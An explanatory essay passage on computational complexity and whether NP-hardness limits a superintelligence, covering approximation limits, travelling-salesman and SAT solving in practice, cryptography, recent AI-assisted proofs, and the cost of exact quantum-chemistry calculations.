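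But P ≠ NP would rule out much less than people often suppose. It would not make any single input hard, since for each one a trivial program prints the right answer. It also would not rule out success on typical inputs. *The P versus NP Problem* (2010) points out that every problem in NP might still have a polynomial-time method that works on "most" of them.

We also would not learn from a proof that P ≠ NP how long a problem of any particular size must take. A proof that SAT needs at least 1.0001^*n* steps for formulas with *n* letters would establish P ≠ NP, because an exponential eventually overtakes every polynomial. Yet 1.0001^100,000 is only about 22,000, so the proof would not rule out a very fast method for formulas with 100,000 letters.

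Small changes to a problem can also greatly change how hard it is. Formulas with only two letters in each bracket, like the one about A, B and C, are easy to solve. "A or B" means that if A is false, B must be true, so a program can follow each choice to its consequences. The formula has no solution only if, for some letter, making it true forces it to be false and making it false forces it to be true. A program can check for this in time proportional to the formula's length. With three letters in a bracket, making one false still leaves a choice between the other two, and the problem becomes NP-complete.

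Showing that a problem is NP-hard is not enough to show that no superintelligence could solve it. One would also have to show that the cases people care about are among the hard ones, and that only an exact answer will do.

### If P = NP

Fifteen years before the P versus NP question had a name, the logician Kurt Gödel saw what a fast method could do. In a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann dated 20 March 1956, he asked how long a machine would need to decide whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. Computational Complexity's *Kurt Gödel (1906-1978)* (2006) reprints the letter in translation.

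In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) explains why asking whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols differs from the older question of whether it has any proof at all. No program can answer the older question for every statement. With a limit on length, a program can try every string of symbols, but for *n* = 1,000 the stars would burn out long before it finished. Gödel saw no reason why a method taking about *n* or *n*² steps could not exist. If one did, he wrote, machines could replace the mathematician's thinking on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. The mathematician would pick an *n* so large that if the machine found nothing, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem.

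He also claimed that the job takes at least about *n* steps, which Buss (1995) proved in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*. That lower bound is far below the number of steps needed to try every string.

The Riemann proof that Levent Alpöge released in November has 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. At about 60 characters a line, that is roughly a billion symbols. On a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second, a method that took exactly *n*² steps would find a proof of that length in one second, while one that took *n*³ steps would need about 30 years, and one that took *n*⁴ about 30 billion years. Alpöge and Claude found their proof without such a method, so people and machines can evidently find some very long proofs even if P ≠ NP. A practical algorithm would be guaranteed to find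 a proof of a given length if one existed, and to report if none did.

Mathematicians might not understand a proof that the algorithm finds. *The P versus NP Problem* suggests writing a program that recognises intelligible proofs, so that the algorithm could search for a proof that also passes this test. Writing the program would be the hard part, because someone would have to say precisely what makes a proof intelligible.

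The same recipe would work wherever a program can check an answer quickly. It would find the best routes and timetables, and the smallest electronic circuit that reproduces a given set of observations, which is one way to define their simplest explanation. It would also break most of today's encryption. MIT Technology Review describes possible benefits in medicine, economics, social science and even politics. Some of these would follow, but only where a program can do the checking. A chemist could find the molecule that scores best on a formula for binding to a protein. But no program can check whether a molecule cures Alzheimer's disease, so P = NP would provide no way to search for such a molecule.

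All this assumes that the algorithm is usable, but a proof that P = NP might show only that a fast program exists, without providing it, as has happened elsewhere in mathematics. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour's work on networks implies that some program can test in about *n*³ steps whether a network can be placed in space without any of its loops forming a knot, but for decades nobody could write that program down.

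If P = NP, we already have a program that finds solutions to satisfiable SAT formulas in polynomial time. In 1973 Levin described a method that runs every possible program side by side, gives shorter programs more time, and checks each output against the formula. If any program finds solutions in polynomial time whenever they exist, so does Levin's method. But if the shortest such program were 1,000 bits long, Levin's method would be slower than that program by a factor of about 2^1,000, and learning that P = NP would not make the method any faster.

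Even a known program could be too slow to use. Aaronson compares a polynomial method that takes *n*^10,000 steps with an exponential one that takes 1.00000001^*n*. The exponential method is faster for every *n* from 2 to about 31 trillion. In practice, polynomial methods have rarely been this slow, and their exponents tend to fall once people work on them. The Kanpur test for prime numbers first took about *n*¹² steps for a number with *n* digits, and later versions take about *n*⁶. Still, Nicky Mouha, a former government cryptographer, rightly cautions in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) that P = NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice.

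### When a good answer is also hard to find

A planner who can't find the best answer might settle for one guaranteed to be nearly as good. The *approximation ratio* of a method is the guaranteed quality of its answer as a fraction of the best possible. For some problems, fast methods can bring this ratio as close to 1 as anyone likes, but for others, if P ≠ NP, no fast method can beat a certain ratio below 1.

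MAX-3SAT is the problem of making as many brackets as possible true in a 3-SAT formula. Suppose every bracket contains three different letters, and a coin toss sets each letter. A bracket is false only if all three tosses go the wrong way, which happens one time in eight, so on average 7/8 of the brackets are true. A program can guarantee at least 7/8 by setting the letters one at a time, always choosing the value that leaves the higher expected number of true brackets.

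In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to make any fixed fraction of the brackets above 7/8 true, even for formulas in which some choice makes every bracket true.

His proof builds on the 1992 PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem. Under this theorem, a program can quickly rewrite any proof of a yes answer to an NP problem so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of bits, chosen at random. The checker always accepts a correct proof, and if the true answer is no, it rejects any supposed proof at least half the time. Twenty independent checks reduce the chance of wrongly accepting a proof to less than one in a million, however long the proof is.

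This bears on approximation because each random check is a small condition on a few bits, much like a bracket in a formula. If the answer is yes, some proof meets all the conditions, and if it is no, every proof fails a substantial share of them. Håstad sharpened this into a translation from SAT to formulas with a similar gap. With 1,000 brackets, for instance, either some choice satisfies all 1,000 or no choice satisfies more than, say, 876. A method that guaranteed 88 per cent of the best possible would satisfy at least 880 brackets in the first case and at most 876 in the second, so it would solve SAT.

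MAX-CUT, a less settled case, is the task of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Assigning each point by coin toss guarantees only half the best possible number on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson raised this guarantee to about 0.878 of the best with a geometric method. It represents each point as an arrow from the centre of a many-dimensional sphere to its surface, and arranges the arrows so that linked ones point as far apart as possible overall. It then cuts the sphere in half at random through the centre and groups the points by which half their arrows fall in.

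If two linked arrows form an angle θ, the slice separates them with probability θ/π. The link adds (1 − cos θ)/2 to the total that the arrangement maximises, and that total is at least the number of links in the best cut. The probability divided by the link's contribution is smallest when θ is about 134 degrees, where it is 0.742/0.845, or 0.878. On average, the method therefore cuts at least 0.878 times as many links as the best cut.

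Håstad's work shows that if P ≠ NP, no fast method for MAX-CUT can guarantee more than 16/17, or about 0.941, of the optimum. To close the gap between 0.878 and 0.941, computer scientists rely on the unique games conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. As *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) explains, it concerns colouring a network in which each link has a rule matching every colour at one end to a colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, you can find it quickly by trying each colour at one point and following the rules outwards. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some colouring obeys nearly all the rules from networks where every colouring breaks nearly all of them. If this is true and P ≠ NP, 0.878 is the best guarantee any fast method can give for MAX-CUT. The claimed proof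 among OpenAI's October manuscripts would settle the matter if it holds up.

Two more problems show how widely guarantees can differ. The knapsack problem is to pack the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. The clique problem is to find the largest group of people who all know one another.

| Problem | Best ratio a known fast method guarantees | Ratios that P ≠ NP rules out |
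|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | any ratio below 1 | exactly 1 |
| MAX-CUT | about 0.878 | above 0.941 |
| MAX-3SAT | 0.875 | above 0.875 |
| Clique | no fixed ratio | any fixed ratio |

People already have a near-optimal method for MAX-3SAT. It uses little more than coin tosses, and if P ≠ NP, even a superintelligence could not improve its guarantee at all. But this limit applies only to what a method can guarantee for every formula. A good program may satisfy every bracket of a particular formula, and the theorem doesn't limit how often a better reasoner could do so.

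### Harder problems and stranger machines

Some problems appear to be harder than anything in NP. The class PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One of them is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in Hex, a board game, on a board of any size. A winning plan must include a reply to everything the opponent might do, so there is no obvious short proof that one exists. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, though almost everyone expects it. For chess on an *n* × *n* board there is a proof: working out who wins takes exponential time, whatever the answer to P versus NP. (The ordinary 8 × 8 game is a single finite problem, so the theorem does not apply to it.)

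Undecidable problems are harder still, because no program can solve them at any speed. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. Suppose some program H could. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

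This limit doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, and no increase in intelligence would remove it. But it rarely matters for the world's large problems. As Aaronson says, almost everything we want to compute is computable, and the difficulty is doing it in a reasonable time. Undecidability, too, concerns a method that works on every input, and programmers often prove that a particular program stops.

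Quantum computers are the best-known candidate for a machine that could escape some of these limits. A large enough one could factor numbers in polynomial time, which no known method for ordinary computers can do. But Aaronson warns on his blog that quantum computers won't solve hard problems instantly by trying all solutions in parallel. If a quantum computer can only test candidates, it can search 2^*n* of them in about 2^(*n*/2) steps, and no quantum method of this kind can do better. This useful speedup roughly doubles the largest *n* it can handle, but the number of steps still grows exponentially. Most researchers believe, though no one has proved, that quantum computers cannot solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time.

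A recent AI result may explain where the larger quantum speedups come from. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* reports that on 6 November 2026 the company Physical Superintelligence announced a proof, found with an unreleased Anthropic model, of a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in 2008. The conjecture is roughly that exponential quantum speedups require special structure in the problem, at least when we measure speed by how many times a program reads its input. The proof has a Lean version but has not been peer reviewed.

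### The question in December 2026

P versus NP is still open. In a 2019 poll by the computer scientist William Gasarch, 88 per cent of respondents expected P ≠ NP. Their main evidence is that people have looked for fast methods for thousands of NP-complete problems, often with a lot of money at stake, and found none. A fast method for any one of these problems would have proved P = NP, so this failure is stronger evidence than experts' failure to solve a problem usually is, but it is the same kind of evidence.

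The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI claimed in October to have disproved, is the conjecture that 3-SAT takes at least *c*^*n* steps on its hardest formulas, for some fixed *c* above 1. Anthropic also claims a disproof, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI's algorithm counts all of a formula's solutions exactly, rather than only deciding whether one exists, and does so in subexponential time and polynomial memory. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but one that is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

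Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, are organising a review with Ryan Williams of MIT. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that they asked people not to treat their involvement as certification. Williams had doubted the hypothesis for years and felt vindicated.

"Subexponential" covers a wide range of running times. If an algorithm took 2^√*n* steps, a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second could handle about 3,600 letters in a second. If it took 2^(*n*/log₂ *n*) steps, the same machine would need tens of thousands of years for 1,000 letters. Neither running time is polynomial, so the disproof would not settle P versus NP. But it should make people a little less sure that P ≠ NP, since many experts had believed the stronger hypothesis for much the same reasons.

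A result in the other direction came a month later, on 23 November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that the conjecture is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP in which variables can take values such as fractions, not just 0 and 1. The proofs concern two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a 2 × 2 grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. An *n* × *n* grid has *n*! such products. The minus signs allow a program to find the determinant in about *n*³ steps without working out all the products. The proofs show that no polynomial-sized sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent.

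OpenAI's and Anthropic's proofs that VP ≠ VNP both have Lean versions, and Anthropic's passed three independently written checking programs, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. Many specialists regarded the conjecture as a step toward settling P versus NP, but it does not imply P ≠ NP.

The next day OpenAI claimed to have found the exact exponent for multiplying large matrices, 2.25, and to have proved that no method can do better. Many researchers had hoped to lower the exponent from the previous best, 2.3714, to 2. If the claim is right, decades of slow progress had left room to lower it by about 0.12, and no further reduction is possible.

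A few years ago nobody knew how to begin on P versus NP. "There's no road map," Sipser said in Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023). In late November 2026, according to Basu and Sabin, Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. A proof would make Håstad's 7/8 limit, which is now conditional, a theorem about every possible reasoner, but it would not slow down any program now in use.

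## Why are problems that are hard in theory often solved in practice?

Delivery firms, airlines and chip makers work on NP-hard problems every day and usually get answers close to the best possible. Yet several writers have argued that computational hardness will keep AI from ever becoming very powerful.

### The argument that hardness keeps AI weak

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that runaway exponential growth in their intelligence would follow. One of his reasons is that even exponential growth in computing power can't keep up with the difficulty of some problems as they get larger. Suppose computers double in speed every two years. If a problem takes *n*! steps, solving it for *n* = 21 in the same time as for *n* = 20 needs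 a computer 21 times as fast, which means a wait of almost nine years.

Walsh considers the objection that much of complexity theory is about the worst case, whereas AI systems mostly use heuristics, which often work on problems that are intractable in the worst case. He answers that heuristics have fundamental limits too, so a superhuman intelligence will still be unable to solve some classes of problem well, "even approximately".

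The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, reconstructs a longer version from the writings of the technologist Ramez Naam and the former Microsoft executive Nathan Myhrvold. Naam argued that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. Myhrvold argued that some mathematical problems are so complicated that they will always challenge computers. With the gaps filled in, the argument goes roughly like this:

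1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to do are NP-hard or harder.
2. Nobody can do such tasks except at small sizes.
3. The best agent can therefore handle only slightly larger cases than its rivals.
4. Slightly larger cases bring slightly larger rewards, which make little difference in the long run.

If these premises are true, even many superhuman AI systems would change the world only a little. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows, but thinks every premise is questionable or false. The last premise is about the value of a small advantage. The others are about computing, and we can compare them with what computers have done.

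### The shortest route through 85,900 points

Journalists often use the travelling-salesman problem as an example of the impossible, which makes it a good test of whether NP-hard tasks are feasible only at small sizes. In 2025 William Cook of the University of Waterloo, Keld Helsgaun and two colleagues found the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, and proved that no rearrangement would save even one second. The number of possible tours has more than 367,000 digits. Waterloo's *korea81998* quotes a *Washington Post* claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between just 22 cities. That is about right for a laptop that checks every route, since there are 21!/2, or 2.6 × 10¹⁹, and checking a billion a second would take about 800 years.

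They did it with a lower bound. To see how such a bound works, imagine six villages in two valleys, three in each. A trip between villages in the same valley takes 1 hour, and a trip to the other valley takes 10. We want the shortest round trip through all six.

We give each road a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the tour uses it, 0 means that it doesn't, and fractions are allowed. The numbers on the roads at each village must add up to 2, because a tour arrives once and leaves once. We then look for the numbers that give the smallest total length, where each road's length is multiplied by its number. Every real tour obeys the rule, so this total cannot be longer than the shortest tour. Linear programming, a standard technique, finds it quickly even with huge numbers of roads.

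The first bound is poor because two separate triangles, one in each valley, obey the rule and take only 6 hours in total. We therefore add another rule, that the numbers on the roads between the valleys must add up to at least 2. Every tour obeys it, since anyone who crosses has to come back. The numbers on all the roads add up to 6, so at least 2 of the 6 must be on 10-hour roads, and the bound rises to 2 × 10 + 4 × 1 = 24 hours. A tour that visits one valley, crosses, visits the other and returns takes 24 hours, so we know, without checking the other tours, that none is shorter.

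For large problems, a program adds thousands of such rules. When new rules stop helping, it picks a road and splits the tours into those that use it and those that don't. It computes a bound for each group and keeps splitting until no group could contain a tour better than the best one known.

*Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) describes the proof for an even larger case, which came from a chip-making application at Bell Laboratories, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. Helsgaun's heuristic program had found a tour of 142,382,641 units. With 18,312 rules, the lower bound came within about 963 units of that length, and splitting the tours into groups closed the remaining gap. The original computation took more than 136 years of processor time, while checking the finished proof took about 24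 days.

Nobody has solved the World Tour, a travelling salesman problem with 1,904,711 towns and research bases worldwide. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* gives the best known tour as 7,515,756 km, found by Yuichi Nagata in October 2025, and the best lower bound as 7,512,218 km. The best known tour is therefore at most 0.0471 per cent longer than the shortest possible one. Gwern gives a figure of 0.0474 per cent for 2007, but only the bound is that old. Judging by Waterloo's list of records, the tour dates from 2011. The record has fallen by 22 km since then, and Nagata's October 2025 tour accounts for 44 metres of that.

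A superintelligence could therefore shorten the World Tour by at most 0.0471 per cent, and probably by much less. When researchers have closed such gaps, they have often found that the tour was already the shortest possible and the bound was too low. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* recounts that within an hour of receiving the data, Helsgaun had a tour of the Korean bars only 0.09 per cent longer than the shortest possible. He found the shortest tour the next day, but proving that it was the shortest took until the following March and about 44 years of processor time.

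NP-hardness doesn't limit people to small cases, and size isn't a good guide to which cases are hard. The University of Waterloo's *XIA16928* lists a travelling salesman problem from chip design with 16,928 points as still open. The best known tour is 52,850 long, and the lower bound is 52,838. Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances* shows a gap of 0.024 per cent between the best tour and the bound for 71,009 cities in China, and 0.031 per cent for 33,708 in Burma.

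A small change to the task can also make proofs much harder to find. If a firm has several vans with limited capacity, the planner must also decide which van serves which customer. CVRPLib, a public collection of such problems, has a standard set of 100 with between 100 and 1,000 customers each. By August 2025 researchers had proved the best known answer optimal for only 61 of them, and exact methods could not solve problems with 1,000 to 10,000 customers. Most of the other 39 answers are probably optimal too, since nobody had improved on any answer in the set since June 2021. But people still find better answers to some routing problems, and CVRPLib's *Updates* records five on 25 November 2026 for a version in which customers must receive their deliveries at certain times.

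### Ways round hardness

The claim that most important tasks are NP-hard is partly true, since timetabling, packing and routing are all NP-hard in their general form. Gwern replies that the hardness proofs are about methods that handle every input, always finish quickly and return the best answer. People rarely need all three at once.

People solving practical problems can use a method that is slow on the worst inputs. One example is the simplex method, a common way to do linear programming, although linear programming is not NP-hard. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems with *n* variables on which the method takes 2^*n* − 1 steps, so with 100 variables it would never finish in practice. Such problems almost never arise unless someone builds them deliberately. On problems from business and engineering, the method typically takes a few times as many steps as there are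 constraints.

Random choices can also help. In 1999 Uwe Schöning analysed a simple method for 3-SAT. It sets all the letters by coin toss, picks any false bracket, switches one of its three letters at random, and repeats. If it hasn't found a solution after 3*n* switches, it starts again with new coin tosses. If a solution exists, the method finds one after about (4/3)^*n* fresh starts on average, even for the hardest formulas. With 100 letters that is about 3 × 10¹² starts, compared with about 10³⁰ possible combinations. The work still grows exponentially, and most researchers doubt that randomness alone could make NP-complete problems easy.

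Many real tasks also have structure that the general problem lacks. Assigning rooms to meetings looks as hard as timetabling exams, because two meetings at the same time can't share a room, but here the times are already fixed. We can go through the meetings in order of starting time, reusing a room if one is free and adding another only if none is. If this uses 12 rooms, at some moment 12 meetings were running at once, so no plan could have used fewer.

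The World Tour shows how much we can gain by accepting a very good answer instead of the best one, and how much better results can be than theory guarantees. According to Nautilus' *One-Way Salesman Finds Fast Path Home*, when distances are the same in both directions, computer scientists have long known how to find a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. That guarantee would allow a World Tour of 11 million km. The heuristics behind the record tours offer no useful guarantee in advance, yet their result is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length.

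Finally, people can change the problem. Gwern's example is a warehouse robot that navigates worse than a human worker. The owner can paint lines or put barcodes on the floor so that the robot always knows where it is. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard* uses packing a suitcase as an example of a hard problem. A reader points out in the comments that people who can't fit everything in leave something behind or buy a bigger suitcase.

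### Logic formulas and the game of Go

Engineers now routinely solve SAT problems with millions of variables. Chip designers, for example, use SAT to look for errors. They write a formula that is true exactly when an input makes the chip give a wrong answer. If a SAT program finds a solution, it has found a bug, and if it proves there is none, the chip does what the designers specified.

These programs learn from dead ends. A program sets one letter to true or false, works out which others it must now set, and continues until it finds a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it looks for the few choices that caused it. Suppose that in a formula with 100 letters, making A true and B false always leads to a contradiction. The program adds the bracket "not A or B" to the formula, which rules out a quarter of all 2^100 combinations without having to check each one.

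This method seems to suit industrial formulas because many of their contradictions have such small causes, though researchers do not fully understand why it works so well. Random formulas usually lack this advantage. A random formula with about 4.27 three-letter brackets per letter is about equally likely to have a solution or not, and one with a thousand letters can take longer than an industrial formula with a million. The claim that people can solve hard problems only at small sizes is roughly right for these random formulas.

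Go is harder than SAT in theory. J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that working out who wins on an *n* × *n* board under Japanese rules takes exponential time in the worst case. As with chess, the theorem does not apply to the ordinary game, but the 19 × 19 board still has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far too many to search. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. One neural network selected a few promising moves and another estimated who was ahead, so the program could ignore nearly all possible continuations.

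Myhrvold named chess and Go as AI's most impressive achievements. Gwern remarks that both games have the same kind of computational hardness that Myhrvold expected to keep mathematics out of computers' reach. To beat Lee Sedol, AlphaGo only had to make fewer mistakes than he did, and nobody knows how far either player was from perfect play.

Go also shows how a heuristic without guarantees can fail. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat a leading Go program in 14 games out of 15. He exploited its tendency to misjudge large groups of stones that formed a ring, a weakness another program had found by playing against it. Such positions almost never occur in normal games, but an opponent who knows about them can create them deliberately.

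### How much further can the best solver get?

If two solvers use the same exponential method, the faster one can handle only slightly larger cases, as the argument assumes. For example, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) reports that its program solved 300 formulas in this year's SAT Competition on 32 processor cores, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. On 800 cores, with a limit of 200 seconds, it solved 301. The larger machine had five times as much processor time for each formula and solved only one more, although it gave its answers much sooner.

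Better methods have made far more difference than faster computers. According to the University of Waterloo, the largest travelling-salesman problem solved grew from 49 cities in 1954 to 85,900 points in 2006. Computers became enormously faster over that period, but no increase in speed would have let a program solve the larger problem by checking every route. For SAT, researchers separated the two causes by running old programs on new computers and new programs on 20-year-old computers, and found that better methods mattered more.

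Methods are still improving. In 2021, Cook's team needed about 97 years of processor time to prove that a tour of 57,912 Dutch monuments was the shortest possible, but they needed only 44 years for the 81,998 Korean bars. For the Korean problem, they spent more effort on the bound for each group of tours, so they had to examine 2,121 groups instead of 386,025. Cook wonders, though, whether the team was lucky with the Korean data.

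AI systems now write SAT programs as well. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes SATLUTION, in which language models repeatedly rewrite a whole SAT program and keep the changes that test well. It started from five programs entered in the 2024 competition and used only that year's test problems. According to its developers, the resulting programs beat the human-designed winners of the 2025 competition. AutoSAT, which Sun and colleagues built to improve such programs' heuristics, had more modest success. It beat MiniSat, an older program, on 12 of 19 sets of problems, but beat Kissat, one of the best, on only 4.

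How much a better solver could gain therefore depends on how close existing solutions are to optimal, and a problem's complexity class is a poor guide to that. The best known solution to the World Tour is within 0.05 per cent of optimal. In Go, which is harder in theory, the best professionals turned out to have a lot of room for improvement.

### Where hardness does protect

Walsh is right that heuristics have limits, as the travelling-salesman problem shows. Suppose we have a map of *n* towns and want to know whether some round trip visits each town exactly once, using only roads on the map. This question is NP-complete. We can turn it into a travelling-salesman problem by giving every road on the map a length of 1 and adding a link of length 1,000*n* between any two towns with no direct road. If the round trip exists, the shortest tour has length *n*. If it doesn't, every tour uses an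 added link and is longer than 1,000*n*. A fast method that always found a tour at most 1,000 times the shortest length would therefore answer the question. The same construction works with any other number in place of 1,000, so if P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee a tour within any fixed multiple of the shortest length.

But these prices are unrealistic, because real travellers who find no direct road can go through other towns, so the trip never costs more than the detour. The guarantee of at most 1.5 times the optimum relies on this fact.

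Cryptographers, by contrast, have to design difficult inputs. Anyone who sends a bank password over the internet needs an eavesdropper to fail on practically every key, not just on the worst one. P ≠ NP would not ensure this, because a fast method might still break all keys except one in a billion. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described a hypothetical world called Heuristica, where P ≠ NP but every problem in NP is easy on typical inputs, and nobody has proved that we don't live in it.

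Cryptography also needs a quick way to produce hard problems together with their solutions, so that the intended recipient can read the message. This is difficult to achieve. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an early system based on an NP-complete problem: find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. The problem is easy if each number is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones. With the list 2, 3, 7, 15 and a total of 18, we must use 15, because the others only add up to 12, and that leaves 3. The recipient used secret arithmetic to disguise such a list as an ordinary one. In 1982 Adi Shamir found a fast way to undo the disguise, which showed that the system's keys were easy cases of a problem that remained hard in general.

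Many of today's systems rely instead on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large prime numbers chosen at random. Most experts doubt that factoring is NP-hard, but they trust that it is difficult because people have tried for decades to find a fast method for ordinary computers and failed.

Sound cryptography protects a message only from attacks on the mathematics, so this is another case where an attacker can change the problem. Gwern lists ways America's National Security Agency has got round encryption, such as intercepting computers in the post to plant bugs in them, stealing keys, and building weaknesses into software.

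Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013, draws a stronger conclusion from cryptography in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. He argues that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence" because the word has no exact meaning in mathematics or computer science. But hardness has a precise definition that covers every possible method, however clever its inventor. He expects hard problems to limit AI systems just as they limit people. He says that if we want to put obstacles around AI, we should build them from such problems, as cryptographers do.

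Adams's definitions are right, and arguments about superintelligence would be better if more of them used terms this exact. But hardness in this sense describes a whole family of inputs, while a real task usually involves one input or a narrow selection of them. His examples of hard problems are the travelling salesman, SAT and packing a bag of limited capacity, and people regularly find excellent answers to very large cases of all three.

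*Many Common Problems are NP-Hard* mostly agrees with Gwern, and in a reply to readers its author calls complexity only "a soft limit in some circumstances". That seems about right. If P ≠ NP, the label "NP-hard" is a good reason not to expect a fast method that always gives the exact answer. But the label can mislead in both directions about how well a superintelligence would do at a particular task. People plan routes almost perfectly even though route planning is NP-hard, and much of the world's banking is protected by the difficulty of factoring, which probably isn't NP-hard.

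## Can calculation replace experiment in chemistry and biology?

Erwin Schrödinger published the basic equation of chemistry in 1926. Three years later, the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known, but that applying them exactly led to equations much too complicated to solve. A superintelligence with a fast, exact method for solving them could predict what a new drug molecule or battery material would do without anyone making it. Nobody has such a method, so how far calculation can replace experiment depends on how good the approximations are and how much better they could get.

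### The cost of an exact answer

Schrödinger's equation describes electrons with a wavefunction, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. Because electrons repel one another, we can't treat them one at a time. Suppose we divide space into a grid with 10 points in each direction, or 1,000 points in all. One electron needs 1,000 numbers, two need a million, and *N* electrons need 1,000<sup>*N*</sup>. A sodium atom and a chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons, so their wavefunction would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

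Chemists reduce the number of electron arrangements by letting electrons occupy only a limited set of orbitals, which are standard patterns for where an electron may be. Propane has 26 electrons, 13 of each spin, and the smallest standard set gives it 23 orbitals. There are 1,144,066 ways to put 13 electrons into 23 orbitals, and squaring that for the two spins gives 1.3 trillion combinations. *Go Green* (Loos, Damour and colleagues, 2024) describes a calculation that included all of them, the largest of its kind at that time. The same count for hexane, which has six carbon atoms instead of three, gives about 2 × 10²⁴ combinations.

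A calculation for a single magnesium atom has since set a new record. *Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction* (2025) reports that it included more than 10¹⁵ combinations and used 1,500 computing nodes for up to 8.6 hours. Even these results are exact only for the orbitals included. The propane calculation included only 23 orbitals, so its answer is still well off the true energy.

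Most of the combinations hardly matter, however. Loos and colleagues picked out the important ones for propane and, with a fraction of the computation, got almost the same energy, to far greater precision than chemists usually need. *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage* (2024) conjectures that something similar holds for real chemistry in general, so that the computation required by good approximate methods on ordinary computers grows only polynomially with the size of the system. The main evidence is that what happens in one part of a molecule or solid depends mostly on its immediate surroundings. There is much less evidence about how fast the computation grows as the allowed error shrinks.

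*Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (2022) looked at the most common task, finding the lowest energy of a system's electrons. It concluded that nobody had yet found evidence that quantum computers have an exponential advantage across chemistry, though people often expect them to remove the difficulty. One reason is that methods for ordinary computers may already avoid the exponential cost in typical cases.

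### What density functional theory gives up

In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the electron density, which is how concentrated the electrons are at each point in space, is enough to determine the lowest energy. On the grid above, the density of the salt unit takes 1,000 numbers instead of 10⁸⁴. A year later Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham turned this into a practical method. It treats each electron as if it moved independently in an average field and adds a correction, the exchange–correlation functional, for how electrons actually avoid one another.

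Density functional theory (DFT) would be exact if anyone knew the exact functional. Nobody does, so chemists choose from hundreds of approximate ones. With these, computing time grows only as the cube of the number of electrons, so doubling the size of a molecule makes the calculation take eight times as long.

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that anyone will find a fast formula for the exact functional. *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* (2007) shows that such a formula would give a fast method for every problem in QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, and therefore for every problem in NP. But this is another worst-case result, and *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013) points out that it does not show how far current practice is from the limit. The hardness results also rely on magnetic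 fields that vary from place to place, and by then nobody had proved the same for electrons under electric forces alone.

Today's functionals make errors large enough to distort predictions of how fast reactions run. Chemists usually aim for errors of no more than 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol). At room temperature, an error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted speed about fivefold, and an error of 3 kcal/mol changes it about 160-fold. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares functionals on a standard collection of 55 sets of chemical problems. The popular functional B3LYP has a weighted average error of 6.38 kcal/mol, and the best of the other conventional functionals listed has 3.23. Both are "hybrids", which treat part of the electrons' interaction more exactly, and the computation they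 need grows as the fourth power of the system's size.

### Predicting a band gap

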